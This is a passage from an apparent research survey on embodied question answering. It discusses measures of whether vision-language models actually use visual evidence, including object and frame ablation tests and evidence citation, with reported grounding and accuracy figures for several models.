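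Li and colleagues caution that a correct answer without visible support isn't always a guess from prior knowledge. Their agents also receive text about the results of their actions, which might report that a drawer is stuck, and the judge doesn't see this text. The judge also never reads the agent's answer, so its mark shows what evidence was available but not whether the agent used it.

### Measuring which evidence a model used

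For still images, researchers have tried to measure directly how much a model uses the image. Some add up the attention the model gives to the relevant objects, and others calculate how sensitive its answer is to small changes in each region. When Reich and colleagues ranked the objects in the same images by three such methods, the rankings differed greatly.

A more direct approach is to remove objects and see what happens to the answer. Two earlier measures do this with the model's probability p for its original answer:

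sufficiency = p(all objects) − p(relevant objects only)

comprehensiveness = p(all objects) − p(irrelevant objects only)

A well-grounded model should have low sufficiency, because the relevant objects are enough to support its answer, and high comprehensiveness, because the irrelevant objects are not. But a model that ignores the image also has a sufficiency of 0, the ideal value, because removing objects never affects its answer. If researchers average the two measures separately, a model can look good on sufficiency for one set of questions and on comprehensiveness for another.

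Reich and colleagues propose a test that avoids this. For the same question, the answer must stay the same when the input contains only the relevant objects and change when it contains only the irrelevant ones.

By this measure, between 22.6% and 36.2% of answers were well grounded, depending on the model. Accuracy was a poor guide to grounding. The most accurate model, OSCAR+, was right on 70.5% of the questions, but only 26.4% of its answers were well grounded. The best-grounded model, VLR, was right on only 57.3%.

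Reich and colleagues also checked whether their measure predicts how models perform on questions whose usual answers differ from those in training, as in VQA-CP. On these questions, UpDn's accuracy fell from about 57% to 44% for well-grounded answers and from about 53% to 30% for badly grounded ones. So the measure helped to identify answers that would fail when the prior became misleading. The grounding mark in EXPRESS-Bench has not had a comparable test.

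The same approach could work in EQA with frames in place of objects. A model would answer each question three times: with all its frames, with only the frames that show the evidence, and with only the others. Much of the labeling this requires already exists for recorded tours. For AbstainEQA, Wu and colleagues had people mark the frames that contain enough evidence to answer each OpenEQA question, and two more people checked the marks. The benchmark's main scores don't use these labels.

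The marks would have to cover every frame that shows the evidence. If the kettle also appeared in an unmarked frame, a grounded model could give the same answer from that frame and fail the test. The number of frames would also have to stay the same, for example with black images replacing the removed ones, so that a model couldn't respond to the count.

In the active setting, every agent gathers different frames, so people would have to mark the relevant ones again for each run. A VLM like the one Li and colleagues use could mark them more cheaply. It would only have to find the relevant frames, because the change in the agent's answers would show whether the agent had used them.

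### Asking the agent to cite its evidence

An agent could also name the frames that support its answer, so that a user who is told the kettle is in the study could check those frames. This would help with an answer like "Jessica", which no frame could support unless the name appeared in it. UNICORNS applies a similar standard without citations by failing any response that makes an unsupported claim about the scene.

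A search found no EQA benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that scores the frames an agent cites, though one may exist. The closest source, *Embodied RAG++* (2026), tests systems that use equipment manuals and records of the scene to choose which robot should act on which object. It warns that a system can choose correctly while citing the wrong passage of a manual or no evidence. The paper's correctness score doesn't detect this, so someone would have to grade the citations separately.

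Those marks would also need checking, because the program that Garg and colleagues used to list supporting frames sometimes left out the frame that showed the answer. An agent could then lose marks for citing the correct frame.

Even a correct citation doesn't prove that the agent used the frame to answer. It could guess "the kitchen" first and then search its frames for one that shows a kettle in a kitchen. A researcher could test this by replacing that frame with one of the same kitchen without the kettle, removing any other frames that show the kettle, and asking the question again.
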